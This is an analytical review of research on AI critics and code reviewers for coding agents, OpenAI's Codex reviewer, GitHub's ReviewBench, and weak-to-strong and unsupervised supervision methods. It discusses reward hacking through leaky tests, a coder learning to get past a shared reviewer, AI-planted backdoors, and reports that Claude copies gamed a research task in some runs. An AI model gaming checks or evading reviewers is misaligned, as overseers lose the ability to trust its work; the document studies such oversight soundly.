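Some of this improvement comes from getting agents to submit their work and has little to do with finding faults. Each agent had 150 steps, and after step 100 the system told the critic to recommend submitting any useful work. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a patch in 36.0% of its runs without a critic and 79.2% with the trained critic. Even the untrained critic produced over half of that agent's gain. Reminders to submit can't explain the results for GPT-OSS-120B or o3-mini, which already submitted in more than 95% of runs. The figures are also slightly inflated because,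 for each pairing, the researchers chose the interval (five or ten steps) that scored better on the benchmark itself.

The benefit carried over to other programming languages, but only weakly. The critics had trained on Python alone. On 300 tasks in other languages, the 8B critic raised two agents' scores by 2.0 points each, or six tasks. (The paper's introduction claims 2.6 to 3.6 points.)

A small critic gained no advantage from being allowed to write code. An 8B critic trained on Opus's detailed comments helped slightly less than one trained on general guidance (12.6% versus 13.8% with Qwen3-32B). The researchers think an 8B critic was too small to learn to write correct code for the agent.

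A different model judged 132 comments from a critic trained only by imitation. It rated 29% as correct and specific, compared with 67% for Opus. Another 53% pointed in the right direction but were vague, and 18% recommended the wrong steps. Agents still solved more tasks with this critic than without one, so the pass rate can improve even when nearly a fifth of the critic's comments are wrong.

### Training the coder and critic together

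In all these experiments, the critic adapts to a fixed coder. Cao and He (2026) trained both at once in *ExecuCritic*, which is a different system from Tao and colleagues' ExecCritic. The coder and critic share a frozen base model, and each has its own small set of added weights.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from tests gives the coder little information, because every program that fails gets the same score however close it came. ExecuCritic adds the critic's opinion. For each task the coder writes eight programs, which a test runner marks as passing or failing. The critic gives each one a short diagnosis and a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to pass. The coder's advantage for a program is then

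*Ã* = *A* + *αρS*

Here *A* is the usual advantage from the test results, and *S* is the critic's score rescaled the same way. The researchers set *α* to 0.5. The factor *ρ* is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group, so it is near 1 when the critic ranks passing programs above failing ones and near 0 when its scores are unrelated to the tests.

In an invented example with four programs, two pass and two fail, so their values of *A* are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the critic scores them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, Spearman's rank correlation *ρ* is 0.89 and the combined advantages are about 1.61, 1.15, −1.15 and −1.61. The coder then learns more from the passing program that the critic scored higher. If the critic's scores were unrelated to the test results, *ρ* would be 0 and the advantages would stay at 1 and −1.

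With Qwen3-8B as the base model, the full system averaged 48.3% over six coding benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for reinforcement learning on test results alone. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks, the scores were 18.3% and 14.6%. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite as the base model, the six-benchmark averages were 49.2% and 45.9%. The training setup favored the simpler method, which got 16 programs per task.

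The critic also helped after training, by choosing which programs to run and commenting when they failed. Cao and He don't describe a separate set of tests for this stage, so the system may have been retrying against the same tests that graded it. Better evidence about the coder comes from removing only the critic's term from its training, which lowered the average from 48.3% to 45.2%. When they instead gave the critic full weight regardless of agreement, the average was 46.0%, so much of the benefit comes from the correlation factor.

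The critic also improved. It learned from the test results and from the type of failure, such as a timeout or a missing import. On validation programs, its rank correlation with the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71. It identified the type of failure more accurately than a prompted critic, scoring 64.6 against 38.2.

Cao and He say they saw no reward hacking and suggest that tying the critic to the tests prevented it. The tie protects against a critic that praises code the tests reject, but not against faults the tests miss, because the critic's training target for a program with such a fault is "pass". A critic that flagged the fault would be penalised, and its lower agreement with the tests would reduce its influence on the coder.

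### Judging long runs

A coding agent may work for hundreds of steps, and its supervisor has to judge the whole record. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a verifier for this task. It reads the record, explains its reasoning and states whether the agent succeeded. Its reward is +1 if its answer matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of whether anyone can use the explanation to repair the program.

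Hu and Chong built their verifier from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote explanations of what made the difference. They trained the verifier on about 10,000 of these explanations, then used reinforcement learning on a much larger set of records. The test set had 43,445 records.

| | Accuracy | Successful runs recognised | Failed runs recognised |
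|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 57% | 85% | Under 1% |
| After learning from explanations | 66% | 67% | 62% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 64% |

About 66% of the recorded runs succeeded, so a verifier that accepted every run would be right 66% of the time. The final verifier is right about 82% of the runs it accepts. However, it still accepts over a third of failed runs, which would worry a supervisor relying on it to catch failures.

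Every record came from one coding model working in one software framework, so the verifier's accuracy on other agents is unknown. Hu and Chong did not measure whether the verifier improves coding. They leave for later work whether it can help repair a failed run or supply a training reward, and whether its explanations are coherent and grounded in evidence.

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses an untrained critic, GPT-5.6 Sol by default, to intervene while an agent is still working. The critic reviews the agent's record at regular intervals and whenever the agent repeats itself, makes an error or claims to have finished. If it finds a problem, it writes a note containing the evidence, a correction and a fixed criterion for whether the problem has been solved. A separate call to the same model then audits the note and can reject it. Once delivered, the note stays open until another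 audit finds evidence that the agent has met the criterion.

A note stays open if the agent follows the critic's advice but the original problem remains. In one example, the agent added the safeguard the critic had suggested, but the required test still failed. Tracking the problem in this way is closer to supervision than giving advice alone.

The main comparison used Qwen3.8-27B as the agent on three sets of long programming tasks. The rival critics included some that review the agent's recent steps and others that score its finished solution.

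| Tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Best rival critic | 71.9% | 78.7% | 39.5% |
| Opera without audits | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

Opera's results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 to 3.5 points, so its lead over the best rivals may be due to chance. The audits made a bigger difference on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that many of the critic's unaudited notes were useless or harmful. Even with audits, the critic sometimes caused agents to fail tasks they had reliably solved alone, more often with the stronger agents.

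Opera's critic writes notes telling the agent what to change, so it can pass on knowledge that the agent lacks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic, Qwen3.5-9B gained 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench and 15.0 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it gained at most 2.7 points when it criticised itself. Most of the benefit to this weak agent seems to have come from the stronger model's knowledge. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE by criticising itself and 8.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol as its critic, so a more capable agent benefits a good deal from the reviewing procedure alone.

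The agents' weights stayed fixed in these tests, but Mei and colleagues also used the critic to produce training data. Qwen3.5-9B attempted tasks while Qwen3.8-27B criticised it, and the researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on its own successful runs. Without a critic, the fine-tuned model solved 38.9% of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro projects it had not trained on, up from 28.7%. Fine-tuning on the larger model's runs gave a similar 39.5%, but reduced the score on Terminal-Bench from 23.6% to 7.9%. The model trained on its own guided runs scored 25.8% on Terminal-Bench.

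The CriticGPT study lacked this measurement. It also complicates using a frozen coder to get oversight without a gain in capability, because a developer who keeps the records of supervised runs can train on them later.

### What the tests leave out

A test-based reward credits a critic only for faults the tests can detect. A critic trained like CTRL's would get no reward for a comment like CriticGPT's on the "/safedir" check unless a test exposed that flaw. If the comment led the coder to break something else, the critic would lose its reward.

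*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows how often incomplete tests reward bad programs. Its experiment trained coding models on MBPP with either the original tests or a stricter set, and kept everything else the same. For one family of models, an audit of all 2,821 programs that the stricter tests flagged as wrongly rewarded found that about half were actually wrong. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward, but this brought no measured change in ability on held-out tasks. The experiment did not train critics, but a critic rewarded according to the same tests would receive the same unearned rewards.

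The studies of critics differ in what they checked besides the pass rate.

| Study | What the critic learned from | Check for supplied solutions | Check of the critic's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues (CTRL) | Whether the revision passed | None, apart from an instruction in the prompt | Accuracy of verdicts |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Opus's comments and a judge's preferences | Copied lines, for Opus only | Another model's rating of the comments |
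| Cao and He | Test results and failure types | None | Accuracy of verdicts and failure types |
| Hu and Chong | Test results | Not needed, as the coder never sees the comments | Accuracy of verdicts |
| Mei and colleagues (Opera) | No training | None | Audits of each note, tested by removing them |

These checks use the same kind of test result that defined success, except for Opera's audits and the model that rated comments for Gandhi and colleagues. Xie and colleagues also measured running time, which got worse. None of the five studies tested whether the critic caught security flaws that the tests missed, or whether its comments helped people judge programs more accurately. The case for calling these critics oversight tools therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of their verdicts, which improved much less than the code did during CTRL's reinforcement learning.

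## The code reviewer inside OpenAI's Codex

A critic that programmers use at work has to be worth the time they spend reading its comments. OpenAI trained one as part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz and colleagues, who reported on it in December 2025, present it as safety research: a check on coding systems that may introduce serious faults by accident or on purpose. It is also a feature of a commercial product. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. (A *pull request* is a proposed change to a shared project, which other people usually review before anyone merges it into the project's code.)

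### Looking beyond the changed lines

Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the *diff*, the lines that a change adds or removes, and perhaps a few lines around them. This is the fastest way to review a change, but it hides faults that depend on code elsewhere. Suppose a change makes the function `find_user` return nothing instead of raising an error when a user doesn't exist. The new lines look fine, but if code in another file still assumes that it will always get a user, the program may crash. A reviewer can only foresee this by searching the rest of the project.

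The Codex reviewer can search all of a project's files and run code. When OpenAI's researchers gave both abilities to GPT-5, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved results further. In a human evaluation on recent changes to popular open-source projects, the trained model's comments were less often incorrect or unimportant than those from GPT-5 when it saw only the diff. The researchers say CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

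GitHub's Copilot reviewer also gathers context from the repository, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). This context can show that a suspected bug is harmless. In a case described in Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026), one AI reviewer warned that an app could crash if a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled missing products. However, switching Copilot to a newer set of search tools at first made its reviews worse, according to GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*.

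### When a comment is worth making

A reviewer's *precision* is the share of its comments that are right, and its *recall* is the share of real faults that it finds. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy. They want comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

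Here P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that the comment is right and wrong. C_saved is the cost avoided if it is right, C_verification is the cost of having a person check it, and C_false alarm is the damage done if it is wrong.

In an invented example, checking a comment takes 10 minutes of a programmer's time, and a false alarm takes another 15.

| Comment | Chance it is right | Minutes saved if right | Net value |
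|---|---|---|---|
| Probable bug | 60% | 60 | +20 |
| Spelling mistake in a note | 95% | 5 | −6 |
| Possible security hole | 10% | 600 | +36.5 |

The spelling comment is almost certainly right but not worth making. Of the three comments, the security warning is worth the most, even though it is probably wrong. With these numbers, a comment that would save 60 minutes is worth making if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. For a comment that would save 600 minutes, the threshold is about 4%.

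The formula therefore favours precision only because of the costs that OpenAI assumes, which the researchers call "an opinionated guess". Developers can adjust the balance with written instructions for a single task or a whole project, asking for only the most critical problems, every possible finding, or something in between. The right setting also depends on what the reviewer is for. Someone who suspects that an AI coder might plant a backdoor should want to see even warnings that are unlikely to be right, which would only annoy a programmer who trusts the AI.

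### Comments that led to changes

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the cloud version of Codex. The author changes the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If each pull request received at most one comment, review would lead to changes in about 17 of every 100 written by Codex. The reviewer can therefore improve the software that people merge even if the coder's weights stay the same.

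A change doesn't prove that the comment was right. Codex often helps make the change, so accepting a comment takes little effort. Programmers also reject good comments. In her talk on the project, Trębacz says she has several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then found after an hour of investigating that it was right.

A comment's presentation also affects whether developers act on it. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, analysed more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools. Concise comments and those containing code snippets were more likely to lead to changes. Training a reviewer to maximise the share of its comments that lead to changes might therefore make its comments easier to act on without making them more accurate.

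This makes the seven-point gap between human and Codex code hard to interpret. The reviewer may make more mistakes about Codex's code, or programmers may care less about improving code they didn't write. The two groups of pull requests may also contain different kinds of work. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this last problem but conclude from such comparisons that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" on Codex's work.

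Programmers were less receptive to CodeRabbit, another company's reviewer. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 reviews that developers had responded to and found that developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because they leave out reviews that developers ignored, while OpenAI's are shares of all comments.

### Reviewing on a small budget

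Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation a useful review needs. They collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. They ran GPT-5.1-Codex as the reviewer with different token limits and measured how many of these problems it found. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the coder had used, it found a large share of the serious ones. A higher limit mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence better match its accuracy.

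The result supports the claim that checking can take less compute than writing, but only for faults that a model had already found and a person had recognised. The set contains no faults that both had missed, so the study can't show how many of those the reviewer would catch. It also doesn't count any new faults the reviewer finds. The researchers note that people would have to check whether new problems raised by a longer review are real. The study could therefore overstate how many faults a short review catches and understate the value of a long one.

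The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known faults in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code dropped faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that model-written code may be harder to verify. Another possible explanation is that the reviewer tends to miss the same kinds of faults as the model that wrote the code.

GitHub's figures give a rough idea of how much extra computation improves code review. GitHub estimated that its cheapest Copilot review tier caught 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review, while the most expensive tier caught 67% at $7.90, according to Help Net Security. Part of the difference may come from the code, because GitHub tested the expensive tier only on internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, and the cheap one on a much larger set that included outside work.

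### A separate reward for training

Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from OpenAI's training-time checks because a false alarm does less harm during training. No person has to read it, so developers can use an over-sensitive check to catch as many mistakes as possible. In the invented example, suppose verification takes no time and a false alarm wastes only 5 minutes. A warning that would save 60 minutes is then worth raising if its chance of being right is above 8%, compared with 33% for a comment that a person must read.

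A training-time check also has more information than a deployed reviewer. It can use extra details about the task, so it can enforce the instructions precisely without guessing what the developer wanted. A deployed reviewer often has to work with incomplete specifications and a project's changing conventions, so it shouldn't be too sure it knows what the programmer meant.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that a checker used both to train a coding model and to review its code could fail at both jobs. The model might start writing overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. If training over-optimises the model against the checker, programmers could also end up relying on a checker that the model has already learned to get past.

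The separation matters to the dispute over safety and capability because a company could give programmers a reviewer like this one without using its verdicts to train the coder. But OpenAI doesn't isolate the two completely. The researchers monitor how well the reviewer grades Codex's output, and Trębacz says in her talk that data from deployment can provide extra training signals for recursive reward modelling. Programmers' responses to an oversight tool could therefore help train later models.

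### One model on both sides

The Codex coder and reviewer are the same underlying model working on different tasks, so Trębacz and colleagues expect their general ability to rise together. A later release fits this expectation. GitHub said that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol both did better than their predecessors in early code-review tests, and OpenAI claimed improvements in coding, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot with smarter coding*. Neither claim shows that one skill caused the other to improve.

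Sharing a model keeps the reviewer from falling far behind the coder, but it risks giving them the same blind spots, as Tao and colleagues also acknowledged in *ExecCritic*. Trębacz warns that the coder might avoid the reviewer "by default" because both belong to the same model. OpenAI has no clean, direct measure of this problem. Its main proxy is how often the reviewer finds problems that programmers act on, which can't reveal faults that the coder and reviewer both miss.

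Trębacz and colleagues also don't report whether learning to review made Codex a better coder. To find out, they would need a controlled comparison like the one in *Critique-Coder*. Ruan and colleagues found a modest gain there, but their models were much smaller, so the result doesn't establish whether Codex improved.

Other researchers have compared review by the model that wrote the code with review by a different model. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The reviewer, which couldn't run any code, read the problem and a draft program, then submitted either the draft or a corrected version.

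| Problems solved | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 drafts | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 drafts | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 corrected 21 of its own failed drafts and broke 6 working ones, so a model can find many of its own mistakes on a second look. Claude corrected 26 of GPT-5.5's failed drafts and broke 5 working ones. Claude may have done better because its blind spots differ from GPT-5.5's, but it was also much better at solving the problems alone. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it corrected 3 failed ones and broke 13 working ones. In one case, Claude corrected a draft without finding a bug, only removing formatting that had stopped the grader from reading the program.

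Records from public projects don't resolve the question. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found that Codex left an average of 0.89 comments per pull request on those written by Codex and 0.91 on those written by other AI products. Codex doesn't appear to go easier on its own code, but comment counts don't measure the faults it missed. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the coder, a related model or an independent one.

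### GitHub's ReviewBench

In October 2026, GitHub released a public benchmark for AI code reviewers. Zhou and Carderera de Diego (2026), in *ReviewBench*, describe it as built on representative pull requests. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub's ReviewBench puts AI code reviewers to the test*, each reviewer examines the same 219 pull requests from 187 open-source repositories in 19 programming languages. GitHub gave less weight to tiny changes and more to substantial ones, where the quality of review matters most.

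To build the answer key, GitHub gathered possible problems from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models. It merged duplicates and assessed the rest against the same criteria. Later code changes can expose faults that the original reviewers missed. By contrast, OpenAI's budget study included only the faults that its earlier model had reported.

The main score is recall on this answer key. A second group of scores also counts problems outside the key if an AI judge considers them valid. This partly solves the difficulty Trębacz and colleagues had with new findings, but it makes these scores depend on the judge. If the judge and the reviewer make the same mistake about a piece of code, the reviewer could get credit for a false alarm.

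Users can also choose how to balance precision against recall with the F_β score:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives more weight to recall. For example, a reviewer with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67 at β = 0.5, compared with 0.52 for a reviewer with 50% precision and 60% recall. At β = 2, the second reviewer scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.44. A programmer who mainly wants to avoid false alarms and a safety team that mainly wants to avoid missed faults could therefore rank the same two reviewers in opposite orders.

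GitHub has used ReviewBench to test whether different models find different bugs. Help Net Security reports that, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The budgets were equal, so higher spending can't explain the difference. The result suggests that the two models miss somewhat different bugs, though together they still missed about a third of the critical ones. The test also didn't vary which model wrote the code, so it doesn't measure how much worse reviews are when the same model writes and reviews the code.

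A reviewer from a different model family can also raise a coding model's score. GitHub's Rubber Duck feature has GPT-5.4 criticise a Claude model's plans, code and tests while it works. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports GitHub's claim that, on SWE-Bench Pro, this closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. The comparison doesn't include a second Claude model as reviewer, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different family.

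### Relying on a clean review

Programmers may treat the absence of comments as proof that a change is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call this over-reliance a serious risk, and Trębacz says OpenAI has already begun to see people rely on the reviewer in this way. Because the reviewer favors precision, it omits comments that are less likely to be correct, so more changes receive no comments at all. It leaves no comment on 64% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex.

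Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 serious faults enter a project and that human reviewers catch half of them without AI help. An AI reviewer that catches 60 leaves 40. If people still catch half of what remains, only 20 get through. But if people stop looking whenever the AI finds nothing, all 40 get through, and most of the benefit is lost. If people did that with an AI reviewer that caught only 45 faults, 55 would get through, compared with 50 if there were no AI reviewer.

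OpenAI's researchers say that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes later, which is consistent with the reviewer preventing defects, but they give no figures and describe no comparison group. They also report that more than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments are positive, but these reactions don't measure how often it fails to mention a fault.

An outside study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), followed a company as it automated more of its code review. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. Human reviewers still paid attention, leaving about 9% more comments on AI-written pull requests, which also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

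These results are evidence against a large rise in obvious defects at that company. They don't show that AI review reduced defects, because the researchers observed the change and didn't assign some teams to use AI review and others not to. Reversals and bug fixes also happen only when someone notices a fault, so a security flaw that both the AI and the human reviewers missed could remain in the code without affecting either measure.

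## Weak supervisors training stronger models

Weak-to-strong training is meant for cases where the supervisor often can't tell whether an answer is right, whereas a code reviewer is useful when somebody can at least sometimes tell whether its comments are right. Developers train a stronger model on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and measure that model's accuracy, so better oversight produces a higher capability score.

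*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) motivates the method with the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People couldn't reliably judge whether the code did what the user asked or was safe to run. The OpenAI researchers had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman model.

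### Performance gap recovered

Each experiment needs three models.

1. The *weak supervisor* is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The *student* is a large pretrained model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The *strong ceiling* is the same large model fine-tuned on correct labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares their scores on the same test:

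PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The score is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The researchers built two students on newer models that had learned from unlabelled images.

| Student | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
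|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. It was more accurate than the ResNet-50 student but had a lower PGR because its possible gain was larger. PGR therefore can't rank different models by ability. But when the supervisor and ceiling are fixed, PGR rises only if the student becomes more accurate. For ViT-B/8, each extra point of accuracy adds about 5.5 points of PGR.

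### What the first experiments found

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied greatly by task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering topics such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors.

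Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10% of the gap. Reward models make this prediction in RLHF, so this task is the closest to how developers supervise models in practice. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a student to copy its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, the extra term sometimes made the student perform worse.

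A student can outdo its supervisor because pretraining has already taught it much of what it needs, and the labels mainly indicate which task to do. It also helps if the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. When Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's label to every prompt, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. The same could happen with human supervisors, because a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say.

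Longer training can also hurt. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical follow-up, likewise warns against training too long on weak labels, and finds that the weak model's quality limits what the student can achieve.

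### Claude searches for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 research ways to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). Each copy had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. The copies shared findings and code, and a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted.

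The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

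Some of Claude's methods estimate when to trust the supervisor. One starts with the student's prediction on each example before training, estimates how reliable the supervisor is on examples of that kind, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. As an invented example, suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. The chance that A is better then falls to 73% if the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such examples, or to 31% if it is right 90% of the time. The student then trains on these revised probabilities, and the method uses the student's new predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again.

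Claude could submit predictions as often as it liked, so the 0.97 may partly reflect fitting methods to that particular test. Claude also gamed the task in some runs, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Better evidence comes from tests on new subjects, where the researchers could adjust the methods' settings but not the methods themselves. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results on coding worse. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own judgements, which were much weaker for code.

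The coding task was to judge whether a given solution to a competition problem was correct. The experiment therefore produced a better checker, but nobody tested whether the student also wrote better programs.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people found helpful. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect they elicited the model's preferences too crudely, by making it choose between two answers with a single token. The announcement says this trial used Claude's most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the Bayesian method described above, which had scored 0.78 in the search. The method that scored 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at production scale.

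### Training on labels that fit together

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a pretrained model label its own training examples, then fine-tuned it on those labels. They call this a special case of weak-to-strong training in which developers ignore the weak supervision.

The method looks for a set of labels that make sense together. Imagine that the model has to mark four claims true or false:

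- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The first two claims can't both be true, and neither can the last two. That leaves several possible sets of labels. If the model has learned what people mean by "harmless", though, marking the second claim true makes it more likely to predict "true" for the fourth as well. Labels that favour honesty and correct code therefore support each other. The method gives each set of labels the score

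*U* = *αP* − *I*

Here *P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others (the sum of the log probabilities), *I* counts contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two. Without *I*, the model could make every label easy to predict by marking every claim true.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and sometimes one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck with a poor early choice.

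The researchers compared Llama models trained this way with models trained on other labels. The reference labels in the last column are correct answers, except for the chat task, which uses ordinary human preferences.

| Test accuracy after training on | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
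| Choosing the better chat answer | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
| Guessing which of two bloggers is a man | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the last task, and the model learned to outperform them without any labels. But the method can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. In a test of an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, the model was asked only which poem was better, and it did no better than chance.

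They also used a variant of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The pretrained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train the assistant. They compared this assistant with one whose reward model was trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because the human labels were especially good in those two subjects. The scores came from another reward model, not from running programs, so they are only indirect evidence about coding ability.

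### When another pattern stands out more than the truth

Unsupervised training is most useful when nobody has the correct answers, but then nobody can check whether it has found the right concept. An earlier method looks for a consistent pattern in a model's internal activity, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that features unrelated to knowledge can also pass that method's consistency test. Wen and colleagues argue that requiring labels to predict one another addresses this problem.

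*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of such methods on harder data. It also tested methods that train on easy labelled examples in the hope that the learning will carry over to hard ones. Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote both this critique and the 2025 paper.

First, they gave the models text with a feature more noticeable than its truth. For mathematics problems, they added a remark that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their factual accuracy.

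The second test, on code, required the methods to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones when the training data was 99% or 100% safe, as a supervisor's data might well be. Each method's score was how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. Only one method scored above 0.75. It learned from a separate set of easy labelled statements, so the imbalance didn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

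For the third test, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tested a substitute for the full method from the 2025 paper. Instead of fine-tuning the model, they repeatedly prompted it with its own earlier labels, which takes less compute and which other work had found to produce labels of similar accuracy. They also admit that some of their data is unrealistic, including the mixture of mathematics and politics. Their results show that good scores on standard benchmarks are weak evidence for using these methods where no one can check the labels, though not that the Claude assistant had learned the wrong concept. A supervisor who used such a method to look for hidden misconduct might not learn that it had failed until something went badly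 wrong.

### Drawing out ability, or making training cheaper

Burns and colleagues argue that people who supervise superhuman systems will be in the weak supervisor's position. A model that writes complicated code may be able to detect whether the code contains a backdoor. People who can't find the backdoor themselves will need to get the model to report it, without correct labels to train with. A high PGR (performance gap recovered) shows that, at least on the tasks tested, training can draw out ability that the supervisor lacks.

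The researchers also expect good methods to be useful with current models, and would take it as a bad sign if none ever were. On this view, better performance is not an objection to the research. But they don't think usefulness now is enough, and they warn that alignment researchers often pursue it and neglect experiments that resemble the future problem.

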